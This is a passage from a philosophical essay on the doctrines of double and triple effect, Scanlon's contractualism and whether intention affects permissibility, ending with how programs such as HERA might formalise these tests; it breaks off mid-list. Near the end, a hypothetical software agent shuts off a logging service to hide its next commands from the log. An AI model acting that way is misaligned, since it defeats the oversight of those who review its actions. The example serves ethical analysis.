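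The philosopher Lawrence Masek, who defends double effect, also accepts that an effect can motivate an action without the agent intending it. On his strict definition, an agent intends an effect only if it is the agent's end or the agent believes it is part of the causal sequence that will produce that end. If the host's end is the fun of the evening, he does not intend his friends' indebtedness, because it does nothing to produce the fun. The collision in Loop, however, counts as intended because it is part of the sequence that saves the five, unless the passer-by's end is the peculiar one of preventing a frontal impact.

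### Kamm's reply

Kamm considers the possibility that the passer-by has exactly this peculiar end and regards everything afterwards, including the survival of the five, as a side effect, but she calls this reading unrealistic. Her better answer is that an act can have an "independent point" even if something else would later defeat it. Suppose someone speeds up a trolley so that it jumps over the five. It lands and hits another person, whose body prevents it from looping back. The extra speed is needed to get the trolley over the five, but the collision isn't. Similarly, the five cannot survive in Loop unless someone gets the trolley off its original course, even though this alone would not save them.

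Kamm's best example is in a footnote to *Who Turned the Trolley?*, from her Tanner Lectures (Kamm, 2013). An air force bombs a munitions plant, foreseeing that the explosion will kill a few children. Ordinarily the enemy would rebuild the plant at once, making the raid pointless, but the children's parents work there and will be too grief-stricken to rebuild it quickly. The air force would not carry out the raid unless it expected the children to die. Kamm maintains that it does not intend their deaths, and that it would be wrong for it to take any extra step to cause them, beyond what bombing the plant requires.

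This example answers the complaint that nobody would aim merely to prevent a hit from the front. Destroying a plant that the enemy will immediately rebuild also achieves little, yet it seems natural to describe the pilots as aiming at the plant and relying on the grief. The example also makes the doctrine look less innocent than the party example does. Planners who reasoned like this would bomb only the plants where children would die, because bombing the others would accomplish nothing. Kamm says that the case is neither ordinary collateral harm nor the deliberate killing of innocent people to cause grief. It seems closer to the second.

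### Does it matter whether an agent acts "because" or "in order that"?

Even if the distinction applies to Loop, Liao questions whether it makes a moral difference. He imagines inviting a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant. The host's aim is for them to have a good time together, but he invites the friend only because he expects him to be so pleased that he insists on paying. The host doesn't invite him in order to get a free meal. Liao thinks this is still manipulative, and that asking openly would be more respectful. It makes little difference if the host resolves not to hint at the size of the bill and to refuse the friend's first offer, the equivalent of declining to give the extra push. Liao says much the same about the party.

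Kamm defends the party on the grounds that the guests only remove a mess that they themselves make, so the host ends up no better off than if they had never made it. Liao answers that friends don't merely aim to break even. Whoever is right, the defence doesn't help in Loop, because the workman did nothing to endanger the five and gains nothing from their rescue. If treating him as available for achieving a goal is objectionable, it is hard to see why treating him as available for removing an obstacle to that goal would be acceptable.

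Masek argues that the distinction does matter because the permissibility of an action depends at least partly on how it shapes the agent's character. A person who aims at harm may become a different sort of person from one who acts knowing that harm will help. This argument will not persuade anyone who thinks that intentions never bear directly on permissibility. Markoč (2016), for example, rejects both double and triple effect for that reason.

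### Which verdicts depend on the new distinction?

The doctrine of triple effect changes few verdicts. Double and triple effect both permit turning the trolley in Bystander, and they forbid both the shove in Footbridge and the extra push. Ordinary double effect can also permit the turn in Six Behind One, if we don't use the counterfactual test to decide what the passer-by intends.

Pruss argued in 2020 that triple effect is double effect with a more generous proportionality condition. In his example, Alice will lose her leg unless you move the tree that has trapped it. Nearby, a bear is about to eat Bob, and moving the tree will make the bear notice Carl and eat him instead. The bear wants only one meal, so Carl's death will save Bob. If Bob's survival can't count in favor of moving the tree because it results from Carl's death, then you would be sacrificing a life for a leg, and you may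 not help Alice. Pruss thinks this is the wrong answer and that Bob's survival should count, since you intend neither man's death.

He adds that the good you do intend must not be trivial. Suppose that eating a mint would redirect a dictator's bomb from one prisoner to another. The number of deaths would stay the same, but eating the mint would still be wrong, because the mint is too trivial a good to justify redirecting the bomb. Saving Alice's leg is important enough to meet this condition.

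If Pruss is right about proportionality, the distinction between "because" and "in order that" matters only where the harm helps achieve the agent's goal. The main examples are Loop, Wagon and the munitions plant, and critics most doubt that the distinction applies in Loop and Wagon.

Kamm does not rely on the distinction alone. In the Tanner Lectures she explains Loop with a "Principle of Permissible Harm", which is mainly about how the harm and the good come about. She argues that turning the trolley away from the five does not *cause* them to be free of that threat, because the turn and their freedom from it are two sides of the same event. Harm that results from such an event can be permissible, even if, as in Loop, it is then needed to keep the five safe, but harm that comes directly from a mere means to the rescue is not. For example, it is wrong to stop the trolley with a bomb if a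 piece of the bomb will kill a bystander. Double effect does not obviously rule out the bomb, since the bystander's death is a side effect and five people live, so Kamm's principle changes more verdicts than triple effect does.

Some of these verdicts are surprising. Brand-Ballard notes that *Intricate Ethics* lets a pilot destroy a munitions factory even if the vibrations will bring down a school's roof, but not if bomb fragments will fly into the school and kill the children. He complains that Kamm treats judgements like this as data, though others would want an argument for them.

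The principle also has trouble with some of Kamm's own cases. In Tractor, a trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading for the five, and the trolley, if diverted, will hit a man whose body will stop the tractor. Kamm suspects that turning the trolley is wrong because the collision has to remove a threat that already existed, not one that the turn created. But if the diverted trolley would press a switch that stops the tractor, and would kill the man only as a side effect, turning it seems permissible. Kamm concedes that her principle, as stated, does not allow this, since turning the trolley still leaves the five facing the tractor.

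Otsuka's looping cases raise a more basic difficulty. Derek Parfit devised a version of Loop in which the track is clear, but the diverted trolley presses a lever that drops someone from a bridge into its path. According to Parfit, Kamm accepted in conversation that the passer-by may turn the trolley. Otsuka also discusses a case by John Martin Fischer, in which a ramp sends the trolley upwards into its victim. Fischer and Otsuka agree that it cannot matter morally whether the trolley goes up or to the right. Yet the ramp case differs from Footbridge mainly in that the trolley is sent to the man, rather than the man to the trolley. Otsuka very much doubts that anyone can find a principle that permits the looping cases and forbids the shove. Anyone who shares his doubt has to either forbid turning the trolley in Loop or permit the shove in Footbridge. The first would be easier to accept, since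 far more people are sure about Footbridge than about Loop.

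## How does Scanlon's contractualism decide which actions are permissible?

Kamm looks for principles that fit her judgements about cases. T. M. Scanlon also requires that we could justify a principle to everyone who has to live with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the standard statement of his test from his 1998 book, *What We Owe to Each Other*. An act is wrong if it would be disallowed in the circumstances by any set of principles for the general regulation of behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) puts the same idea in terms of permission. An act is wrong only if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. So the act is permissible if there is even one principle permitting it that nobody could reasonably reject. A critic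 can't show that an act is wrong just by pointing out that some terrible principle would also permit it.

### Why "could reasonably reject"?

For Scanlon, whether an act is right depends on what people have reason to accept or reject, rather than on whether those it affects actually accept the agent's reasons for it. Suikkanen (2020), in the introductory book *Contractualism*, explains that what people actually accept depends partly on how meek or stubborn they are. Some people think so little of their own interests that they put up with bad treatment, and a test based on actual acceptance would make it right to exploit them. Others refuse to accept even a good justification. Someone who meekly takes on all the housework could reasonably have refused, so her meekness doesn't justify a principle that lets others load it onto her.

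Scanlon now somewhat regrets calling the theory "contractualism", because the name suggests a real or imaginary agreement. He thinks morality rests on facts about people's reasons, whether or not anyone agrees to anything.

A person can reasonably reject a principle only if they also take other people's reasons into account. Scanlon contrasts his view with that of the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who held that each person must have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a moral rule to having no rule at all. One person who thinks the needy don't deserve help could then veto any duty to help them. No one has this veto in Scanlon's view, because each person is looking for principles that others couldn't reasonably reject either, and the needy have strong reasons to reject a principle that lets everyone ignore them.

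### Comparing objections

For Scanlon, a principle is a claim that certain considerations are good enough reasons for acting in a certain way under certain conditions. We test an act by considering two principles, one that permits it and one that forbids it. For each, we imagine that people generally accept the principle and work out what life would be like for people in each position, including those who perform such acts, those who suffer from them and those who live with the possibility of them. We then compare the strongest objection to each principle. If the objection to permitting the act is weightier, someone can reasonably reject the permission. Before concluding that the act is wrong, though, we check whether a narrower permission would do better.

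Suikkanen illustrates this with an act that is mildly amusing to perform and does trivial harm each time, but seriously harms anyone who suffers it repeatedly. Allowing everyone to do it would make some people's lives much worse, while forbidding it would deprive others of only a little fun. The victims have the stronger objection, so the act is wrong, even on an occasion when it would do hardly any harm.

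The burdens don't have to be injuries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lawn will survive if no more than one person in ten walks on it. Someone could object to the disrespect in a principle that lets only a privileged racial minority walk on the lawn, even if she would prefer that nobody did.

The comparison can easily go wrong if it considers only one occasion. Derek Parfit imagined that Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. White has more to lose than Grey, so Parfit took Scanlon's theory to imply that Grey must give up the organ. Most people think Grey may keep it.

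Scanlon replies that Parfit should have compared what it would be like to live under each principle. If people had to surrender an organ whenever someone else would gain more from it, nobody could count on keeping their organs, and White might soon have to give up the one taken from Grey. Everyone is both a possible donor and a possible recipient, and Scanlon thinks the chance to demand an organ isn't worth the insecurity. He concedes that others may disagree, and that this judgement about security is less clear than the verdict it is supposed to explain, that Grey may keep his organ. This seems to deserve more concern than he gives it, since hardly anyone who is sure of that verdict reached it by comparing life under the two principles.

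### Which objections count?

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues, who turn the theory into a formal system, say that the reasons people give for rejecting a principle must be personal, individual and generic.

An objection is personal if it concerns what a principle would do to someone's life. Suppose a principle allows a quarrying company to blow up a beautiful cliff. People who climb there can object to losing the climb, and people who live below can object to the dust. Nobody can object simply that the world would contain less beauty. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé, 2019) gives natural beauty and cultural goods as examples of the impersonal values that Scanlon excludes. The cliff's beauty may still be a reason to preserve it, but it doesn't give anyone grounds for rejecting the principle. Parfit thought that Scanlon should drop the restriction to personal objections.

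An objection is individual if one person can make it on their own behalf. If the police close a road for ten minutes to free a woman from a wrecked car, each of a thousand drivers can object to losing ten minutes. Their delays add up to nearly seven days, but no driver can object to losing that much time, because no single driver does. Scanlon now gives numbers a larger role than he used to, but he still doesn't let a group pool its complaints and reject a principle as if it were one person.

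An objection is generic if anyone in the same position would have it, whatever their tastes. A man whose neighbour practises the piano all evening can object that people need some quiet at home, but not that he detests Chopin. Suikkanen lists bodily harm, loss of control over one's body and the inability to rely on other people's assurances as generic reasons. Because only generic objections count, we can apply the test without asking everyone what they object to, and nobody can strengthen an objection by developing a strong personal dislike.

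### A broken promise

Suppose a woman has promised to drive her neighbour to a job interview. On the way to collect him, she finds a badly hurt cyclist on an empty road with no phone signal. If she stays to help, the neighbour will miss the interview and lose his chance of the job. His loss is a side effect, since it does nothing to help the cyclist. Scanlon's general account of promises can settle whether she may stay.

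A strict principle, on which promises bind whatever happens to anyone else, forbids her to stay. The strongest objection to it comes from the cyclist, who may die on the road. The neighbour has reason to want the principle because he needs the lift. Missing an interview is bad, but much less bad than dying, so the cyclist can reasonably reject the principle.

A loose principle would let people break a promise whenever breaking it would benefit someone else more than it would harm the promisee. It would let her stay, but it would also let her abandon the neighbour for a stranger who needed a lift slightly more. Anyone who depends on promises can object that this would make promises worthless. People who find their promises a burden have a weak reply, because they could have avoided the burden by not promising, so the loose principle fails too.

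An emergency principle would let people break a promise when this is the only way to help someone in serious need. The neighbour has the strongest objection to it, because he loses a job opportunity and everyone's promises become slightly less reliable. But his objection is weaker than the cyclist's objection to the strict principle, and promises remain useful, unlike under the loose principle. If there is no better alternative, nobody can reasonably reject the emergency principle, and the woman may stay with the cyclist. Whether she *must* stay depends on further principles about rescue.

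The emergency principle doesn't specify how serious the need must be. Scanlon calls such principles "schematic". They identify a kind of case and the reasons that normally settle it, but leave people to judge when other reasons are strong enough to make an exception. Computer scientists would call them defeasible rules, which hold unless a stronger consideration overrides them. According to *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Wołk, 2025), Scanlon believes that almost every moral principle has exceptions.

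The British philosopher W. D. Ross would have said the woman had two conflicting duties, to keep her promise and to help the cyclist, and asked which was weightier. Scanlon thinks it is more informative to ask whether the reasons for allowing an exception are good enough, given how far it would weaken everyone's ability to rely on promises. With this question we know what to look for, but the final weighing is still a matter of judgement, as it was for Ross. Scanlon admits that in some cases, such as a promise to someone on their deathbed, the answer may be unclear.

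### Bystander and Footbridge

In Bystander, the workman on the side track can object to a principle that permits turning the trolley, because turning it will kill him. Each of the five can object just as strongly to a principle that forbids it, so comparing the objections one against one produces a tie. Scanlon now argues that a person who wants to reject a principle must consider the reasons of everyone on the other side, and that this can make it unreasonable for one person to insist on being the one who lives. He makes this argument about a rescuer choosing between two groups of drowning people, so extending it to killing is a further step. The extension does fit his view elsewhere that turning the trolley in Bystander seems permissible.

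But the same argument would permit the shove in Footbridge. The man on the bridge has as much to lose as the workman, and his death would also save five people. Suikkanen raises the same problem with a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for the organs. One possible reply is that people have a stronger objection to being killed than to not being saved. This would protect the surgeon's victim and the man on the bridge, but it would also protect the workman in Bystander, since the passer-by kills him.

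A contractualist could instead appeal to control over one's own body. A principle that permits the shove makes everyone's body available to strangers in an emergency, much as compulsory organ donation would, whereas one that permits turning trolleys only makes it more dangerous to stand on a track. This gives the usual verdicts and fits what Scanlon says about Grey's organ. However, a principle that permitted the shove only in runaway trolley cases would make people only slightly less secure, and this small loss probably could not outweigh four extra deaths.

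Suikkanen suggests that contractualists could also recover double effect by treating being the target of someone's harmful intention as an additional burden. Scanlon can't easily accept this, since he denies that intentions bear directly on permissibility.

In a 1998 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon recommends asking which principles that allow others to kill us we could reasonably reject, which leaves the verdict open. According to the encyclopedia, the principles nobody could reject might include the view that saving others doesn't justify killing someone. Scanlon is firmer about a doctor who withholds a drug from one patient to transplant that patient's organs into five others. Prospective patients could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this. But patients need to be able to trust their doctors, and strangers on a bridge have no comparable relationship.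 According to Wołk, Scanlon doesn't expect one principle to explain every case and thinks the bombing cases and the trolley cases need separate treatment.

### Is the test circular or idle?

Scanlon does not allow people to reject a principle on the ground that it permits wrong acts. If they could, we would have to know which acts were wrong before we could apply the test. He also thinks it does not help to say that Grey may keep his organ because he has a right to it, since he wants the theory to explain what rights are and why they matter.

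Critics answer that the test is then redundant. If people can reject a principle because it would let others inflict agony on them, the agony already seems enough to make torture wrong. Judith Thomson suspected that Scanlon had the explanation backwards, and that people would agree to disallow an act *because* it is plainly wrong. Scanlon has since given up part of the claim she attacked. In a 2004 passage that Parfit quotes, he says he should not have presented contractualism as an account of the property of wrongness, and that he can drop this claim without affecting his other claims.

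The promise case suggests a better answer to the charge of idleness. The neighbour loses his chance of the job whether or not the woman acts wrongly, so his loss alone can't determine whether she does. We have to compare it with what other people would suffer under other principles. Torture is a poor test of whether this comparison affects the verdict, because there is usually almost nothing to weigh against the victim's suffering.

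Adams (2001) points out that Scanlon himself described reasonableness as an idea with moral content and admitted that this "invites the charge of circularity". Scanlon (2025) gives a different account. Calling people unreasonable for denying what the evidence clearly shows isn't a moral criticism. Similarly, a person can reasonably reject a principle if they have sufficient reason to reject it, given a specified range of considerations. Scanlon accepts that the moral content comes from specifying that range and from giving similar reasons equal importance, whoever has them. He justifies these conditions by saying that this is an appealing way to live with other people. It would be circular to justify them by saying that others are morally entitled to such treatment.

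The test still requires a judgement that one person's reasons are sufficient in the face of another's. Scanlon considers replacing this judgement with a prudential choice. Anyone might need an organ and anyone might have to give one up, so perhaps the right principle is the one that a person would be wise to choose for themselves. He concludes that the wise choice and the right principle can differ. A person might sensibly choose either arrangement, and choosing for oneself is different from taking the choice away from everyone else. He leaves open whether the remaining judgement is a moral one, and says in *Morality and Responsibility* (Scanlon, 2025) that he is still struggling with how much moral content these facts about reasons already have. A programmer should not expect the test to produce moral verdicts unless they supply some moral judgements.

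### To whom do we owe a justification?

Scanlon holds that this part of morality applies only to rational beings, because only they can have reason to accept or reject moral standards. People who care nothing for morality still keep their basic moral rights. But dogs are left out, and babies and people with very severe cognitive disabilities seem to be left out too. Suikkanen considers a principle that would permit boiling a dog alive on a whim. Dog lovers could object that this would distress them, but their distress is not the main reason it is wrong to boil a dog.

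In 1998 Scanlon suggested that trustees could object on behalf of beings that can't object for themselves. A baby's trustee could reject a principle that let parents leave the baby hungry, because of the baby's hunger and not the trustee's own feelings. Suikkanen also mentions that a being might have a reason to object without being able to voice it. Both proposals would protect the dog. But they make it harder to explain why we should follow the resulting principles, because Scanlon's explanation relies on the value of a relationship in which people recognise one another as able to assess reasons, and a dog can't take part in that relationship.

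Scanlon now sees no need to bring animals into that relationship. What happens to them can give us reasons that are morally objectionable to ignore, even though we don't owe them a justification. He also places some other moral faults outside his theory, such as failing to care about one's children or talents. He has no account of this wider part of morality, so an act can pass the contractualist test and still be cruel. A household robot that relied on the test alone might treat leaving the dog without water as permissible, unless its designers gave the dog a trustee or added a separate rule.

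## Does an agent's intention affect whether its action is permissible?

Double and triple effect make permissibility depend on what the agent intends, and Scanlon's test mostly does not. If Scanlon is right, someone checking a machine's action can often skip asking what the machine was trying to do, which is the hardest question about it. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, defends the relevance of intention but guesses that critics have made double effect a minority view among moral philosophers. As an editor of the journal *Ethics*, he had read submissions that dismissed it in a footnote.

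### Should the pilot look inward?

Judith Thomson's objection begins with a pilot who asks whether he may obey an order to bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital. A believer in double effect would apparently have to reply that it depends on whether he would be aiming at the factory or at the children. Thomson found this reply absurd because the pilot should think about the factory, the hospital and the war, not search his own mind for an intention.

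Thomson also imagined Alfred, who wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may surely give it to her, since she needs it to live. Alfred is a bad man, but in Thomson's view people can be at fault without doing anything impermissible.

McMahan replies that a pilot who sincerely asks what he may do usually has no settled intention to discover by introspection, because his intention will depend on the answer. A pilot who already plans to kill the children is asking whether he may bomb the town in order to kill them, and the answer can be no. This seems to remove most of the oddity, since an adviser can rule out a plan without asking the pilot to introspect.

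Alfred's case shows little about whether intention affects permissibility, because he is also mistaken about the drug. McMahan distinguishes what is permissible given the facts, given the available evidence, and given what the agent believes. Handing over the cure is permissible given the facts but not given Alfred's beliefs, and the same would be true of a loving husband who thought it was poison.

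### Two uses of a principle

In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) tries to explain why double effect is attractive if it is wrong. He thinks that people use moral principles in deliberation, to determine what they may do, and in criticism, to assess how well someone decided, including whether that person gave the right considerations the right weight.

Suppose a man breaks a promise because he can make money by breaking it. We can criticise him afterwards for treating the money as a good enough reason. But if he had asked beforehand why he shouldn't break the promise, we would have told him that he had promised, not that he would be aiming at a profit. His reasoning was faulty because the promise already settled what he should do, so the fault can't explain why breaking it was wrong. Scanlon thinks double effect is mistaken about the terror bomber for the same reason. The bomber did reason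 badly in counting the public's terror as a justification, but that isn't what makes the raid wrong.

Scanlon had worked out much of this in *Intention and Permissibility*, a published exchange with the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. In one of Scanlon's cases, a driver hears on his radio that a car carrying medicine has stalled nearby. The patient waiting for the medicine will die without it. The driver could easily restart the car, but he knows that five other people need transplants and will get the patient's organs if the patient dies soon. It seems impermissible for the driver to just go home. Scanlon's explanation is that the driver has a strong reason to help, and other people's need for the patient's organs doesn't justify an exception, because each person has a special claim over their own body. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the driver would be letting the patient die as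 a means of saving the five.

We can test this kind of explanation by removing the bad intention, supposing the agent is merely negligent, and seeing whether the act is still wrong. *Intention and (Im)permissibility* (2007) describes this as Scanlon's general strategy. It works well for the driver, who would also act wrongly if he went home out of laziness. It works less well for the bombers, because many people would permit the terror bomber's raid if it were carried out without his intention.

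Scanlon holds that principles have their exceptions built in and settle what to do. He rejects principles that merely count for or against an act, a rejection Dancy (2000) challenges in *Intention and permissibility, II*. If a principle can count against an act without settling what to do, an intention to harm could count in the same way, which is nearly all that secular defenders of double effect claim.

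Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in a reply that Wołk discusses, challenges Scanlon's diagnosis by comparing two more pilots. An altruistic terror bomber would profit from the raid but kills civilians only to end the war with fewer deaths overall. A selfish tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory purely for money and doesn't care about the civilians. If people who condemn terror bombing were actually criticising the pilot's deliberation, they should judge the selfish pilot's raid more harshly. But supporters of double effect still object to the altruist's raid. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that they aren't confusing the two uses of a principle, which seems right about anyone whose verdicts follow that pattern.

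### What replaces intention in the bomber cases?

Scanlon still wants to condemn terror bombing, so he needs a reason that doesn't depend on intention. He starts from the rule that people at war may use deadly force that would normally be wrong only if they can expect it to bring a military advantage, such as destroying weapons or a munitions factory. They must also keep the expected harm to civilians as small as they can, and in proportion to that advantage. Frightening the public by killing civilians doesn't count as a military advantage, so the terror raid has no justification and is wrong whatever the pilot intends.

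Suppose a raid on the factory would also kill enough people to make the enemy surrender in fear. Scanlon says this raid is permissible only if it would be permissible as an attack on the factory alone, so the planners can't count the benefit of the terror. On his view, if the factory is important enough, the raid is permissible even for a pilot who flies it in the hope of killing children, though we can blame him severely. A defender of double effect says the pilot acts wrongly. Both sides condemn the ordinary terror raid, so their real disagreement is about this pilot.

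McMahan objects that a military advantage isn't good in itself. It justifies killing only because it helps to win a just war, and terror might do that just as well. Scanlon has to explain why gaining a military advantage can justify civilian deaths when spreading terror can't. Some critics of double effect accept that there is no such explanation. Jonathan Bennett thought that terror bombing might be all right, provided that the bomber considers the harm to civilians and looks for less lethal alternatives.

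Scanlon begins to answer this in his exchange with Dancy, where he suggests that the benefits to others of someone's death or injury can't normally justify killing that person without consent, except in self-defence. This restriction concerns where the benefit comes from, so nobody needs to examine the pilot's mind. But it would seem to forbid turning the trolley in Loop, which Scanlon thinks is permissible. He concedes that the restriction may have to be weaker and more complicated, but doesn't say what the weaker version would be.

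The restriction looks a lot like double effect's means condition without the reference to the agent. *A Defence of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Muir 2001) explicitly divides the doctrine this way, into an "Intentions Doctrine" that assesses the agent and a "Means Doctrine" that assesses the act by whether the harm is part of the causal chain leading to the good. Muir accepts that the Means Doctrine forbids turning the trolley in Loop. But a purely causal rule also condemns Roughley's pilot, whose well-justified raid on a depot happened to end the war through the deaths of children. Scanlon's version handles that case better, because the raid was justified without any benefit from the deaths.

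### Prediction, meaning and blame

Scanlon accepts that intentions can matter because they help predict what an agent will do, which he calls their predictive significance. If someone breaks a promise in order to hurt you, you can expect more harm from them than from someone who forgot. If the hospital turns out to be empty, a tactical bomber will go ahead with the attack, while a terror bomber will look for another crowded building. The expected harm can make an act wrong, and the intention is evidence of that harm. Other people's intentions matter in the same way. You may not buy poison for a neighbour if you have good grounds to think he will use it on his wife, however innocent your own reasons are.

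Intentions also affect what Scanlon calls the meaning of an action, which is the significance, for the agent and for others, of the agent's willingness to do it for the reasons they have. This meaning sometimes affects whether the action is permissible. Suppose you tell a friend about your personal troubles, and he listens only because he plans to put them in a comic novel. He should stop you, because you wouldn't confide in him if you knew his plan. It would also be wrong to feign concern for a rich relative's health to get into the will. Scanlon regards the role of intention in these cases as derivative, because the basic wrong is misleading people or taking advantage of their mistakes.

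Scanlon treats threats and discrimination similarly. As *Threats and Offers* (2008) points out, an employer who threatens to sack someone for refusing to have sex with him changes what the employee's options mean, because agreeing is now a way of keeping the job. According to Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon can explain why this is wrong even if the employer had good independent grounds for a dismissal, because the threat puts the employee unjustifiably under the employer's control. Racial discrimination is wrong partly because it expresses the view that some people are inferior. Scanlon thinks a crucial part of the explanation is that many people share this attitude, so those it targets lose access to important goods.

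Lillehammer doubts that this covers every case. Someone might demand to see your papers only because he enjoys the power, and this seems wrong even if nobody else shares his attitude. Or a friend might tell everyone, in your presence, that you were eliminated in the first round of a talent competition. It is true, and people would have found out anyway, but he tells them purely to humiliate you. Scanlon could say that the friend is exploiting your vulnerability. Lillehammer thinks that anyone who recognises the act as a deliberate humiliation already knows why it is wrong and doesn't need a deeper explanation. Pruss (2023) adds that most dealings between people are partly expressive, since they show respect or disregard. So even if Scanlon is right that intention matters only derivatively, it may still matter in much of ordinary life.

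Blame also depends on meaning, since for Scanlon, to blame someone is to judge that their reasons reveal attitudes that damage their relations with others, and to change one's attitude to them accordingly. People can deserve blame even for permissible acts. Lillehammer describes a Mafioso who one evening pays for his meal only because he feels like showing off. He does nothing wrong by paying, but his host has no reason to think the Mafioso respects him.

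### Can people choose their reasons?

Scanlon has a more general argument against making permissibility depend on intention. He thinks that only things an agent can choose between can be permissible or impermissible, and that people can't choose what to see as a reason, any more than they can choose their beliefs. Suppose a woman saves a man she hates, only because his death would leave her political rival a fortune to spend on campaigning. Telling her to save him for a better reason is useless if she can't see one. Her only options are to save him for this reason or let him die, and saving him is obviously permissible.

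McMahan answers that her reason is unattractive but not wrongful, and double effect forbids only wrongful intentions. He also objects that the argument leads to a false conclusion. Suppose a man could easily save a stranger, but gains nothing by it and can't see the stranger's need as a reason. If permissibility covers only what he can choose, and he can't choose to act on a reason he doesn't see, it isn't wrong for him to let the stranger die. Pruss (2020), in *Reasons as construals*, suspects that the argument also uses "the reasons I take myself to have" in two senses.

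Markoč defends Scanlon's conclusion that intention is irrelevant to permissibility, but finds flaws in Scanlon's argument for it, in Thomson's appeal to oddity, and in the claim that double effect confuses acts with agents.

### Plans and the victim's complaint

McMahan argues against the view that the passer-by may throw the switch in Loop by pointing out that intentions guide what people do next. Suppose that after throwing the switch, she finds that she can free the workman before the trolley reaches him. In Bystander she would clearly have to free him, but in Loop her plan works only if he stays on the track. McMahan thinks that she must free him even in Loop, and that refusing would be hardly different from shoving the man in Footbridge. He therefore doubts that she may send the trolley towards the workman at all. Scanlon could reply that the refusal is a separate wrong, and that her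 intention only helped to predict it. He could say the same whenever a bad intention leads to further bad conduct, so those who think intention affects permissibility also need cases in which it leads to none.

Another defence restates double effect so that it no longer depends on one person's psychology. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that critics misunderstand how intention enters the doctrine, and reformulates it using the distinction between a type of act and a particular instance of it. A reformulation like this would help with a case that Scanlon borrows from Thomson, in which a commander asks the prime minister to approve a raid. It would be strange for the prime minister to reply that her answer depends on what the commander would intend in carrying out the raid. But she can sensibly ask what the raid is for, what would count as success,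 and whether the pilots would still fly if the civilians had left. She can answer these questions from the plan before anyone has chosen a pilot.

Defenders also say that the victims have their own complaint. Quinn, for example, thought that treating people as available for one's purposes insults them. Kamm replies that the victims have no right to have a bomber act for good reasons, because his reasons don't change what happens to them.

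McMahan thinks this reply proves too much. Imagine a murderer is about to kill a man, and you could stop the murder only by firing a gun whose recoil would break several of your bones. You may let the murder happen, since stopping it would injure you so badly. But you want the victim's organs for transplants and fear that the murderer will damage them, so you accept the broken bones and shoot the victim in the head yourself. He would have died at the same time anyway, so you have made him no worse off. Yet he surely had a right not to be killed by you. Kamm and Thomson agree that killing is often worse than letting die, so they can't dismiss intention just because it makes no difference to how the victim fares.

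This leaves open the possibility that people have a right against intentional harm in particular, but doesn't prove it. Scanlon's own theory leaves it open too. He told Dancy that the way to settle the question is to ask whether people would have reason to insist on principles that refer to intentions. Lillehammer thinks that they might, and that nothing in *Moral Dimensions* rules it out.

### When nobody knows what the agent intends

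Suppose a software agent shuts down a logging service on a server that is running out of memory, either to free memory or to keep its next commands out of the log. On Scanlon's view, the shutdown is permissible either way if the memory shortage justifies it and nothing worse is likely to follow. But if the agent is hiding its commands, something worse probably will follow, so a reviewer who ignored its aims could easily misjudge the shutdown. Deception is simpler, because a company that tunes a chatbot's expressions of concern to sell subscriptions is misleading its customers, and they can object to this without settling whether a chatbot can be concerned about anyone.

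A test of permissibility that ignores intention can still depend on the agent's beliefs. Scanlon bases permissibility on what an agent should have known. Elster (2012), in *Scanlon on Permissibility and Double Effect*, argues that it should depend on what the agent actually believed, since the agent has to deliberate from those beliefs. If a hospital robot gives a patient the wrong drug, applying Scanlon's test requires knowing whether the robot should have detected the error, while applying Elster's requires knowing which drug it believed it was giving. Engineers may find either easier to establish than the robot's intention.

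A traditional defender of double effect may not be able to tell whether an action is permissible without knowing the agent's intention. An agent with no intentions is a worse problem, because it can never fail the intention condition. A program that pushed people off bridges would satisfy that condition because it has no mind. Applying the doctrine to plans avoids this result, provided that the program has a plan and the plan controls what it does.

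Whether people may deploy an agent is a separate question from whether the agent acts permissibly. McMahan describes a commander who has two pilots for a justified raid on a military site next to a children's hospital. One would fly for the right reason but would probably miss or be shot down. The other is an excellent pilot who wants to destroy the hospital. McMahan believes that the second pilot would act impermissibly but that the commander may send him, because commanders are responsible for what their subordinates do, not for why they do it. He also thinks that preventing harm matters much more than preventing wrongdoing. He would rather save 101 people from stumbling off a cliff than save 100 from a murderer who was pushing them. So even someone who accepts double effect could deploy a machine with unknown aims for a single justified task, if they knew exactly what it would do. The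 commander knows what the second pilot will do because he picks the target himself, and he would be reckless to let that pilot pick the next one.

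## How can a program tell a harmful means from a harmful side effect?

To apply double effect to a plan, a program needs the plan in a form it can calculate with. In *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, Bentzen (2016) proposed a network of causes and effects with the agents' actions at its roots, and represented an agent's intentions as a set of consequences in the network. For most civilian settings, he preferred a stricter rule than double effect, under which a robot should make things better for most of the people involved without making them worse for anyone. He thought double effect might suit disasters and wars, where many lives are at stake.

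*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents software along these lines. HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") checks a robot's options against several principles, including double effect and a utilitarian principle that permits only the options with the highest total utility.

### Causal agency models

A HERA model lists the available actions, their possible consequences and the mechanisms that connect them. Later versions add background facts, such as whether it is daytime. Every item is either true or false, and the mechanisms can't form a loop, so the program can calculate everything that follows from a given action. Whoever writes the model also assigns utilities and lists what the agent intends by each action.

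HERA's model of Bystander has only two mechanisms: the workman dies if the agent throws the switch, and the five die if the agent doesn't. The workman's death has a utility of −1 and his survival +1, while the deaths of the five have a utility of −5 and their survival +5. If the program sets the workman's death to false, the five still survive, so by the but-for test his death isn't a means. But the model contains no trolley, track or collision, so the same two mechanisms describe Loop, and a program with only this model couldn't tell the two cases apart.

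HERA permits an action under double effect if it meets five conditions. Write *u(x)* for the utility of *x*, and *x ⇝ y* for "*x* is a but-for cause of *y*". For an action *a*:

1. *u(a) ≥ 0*. The action isn't bad in itself.
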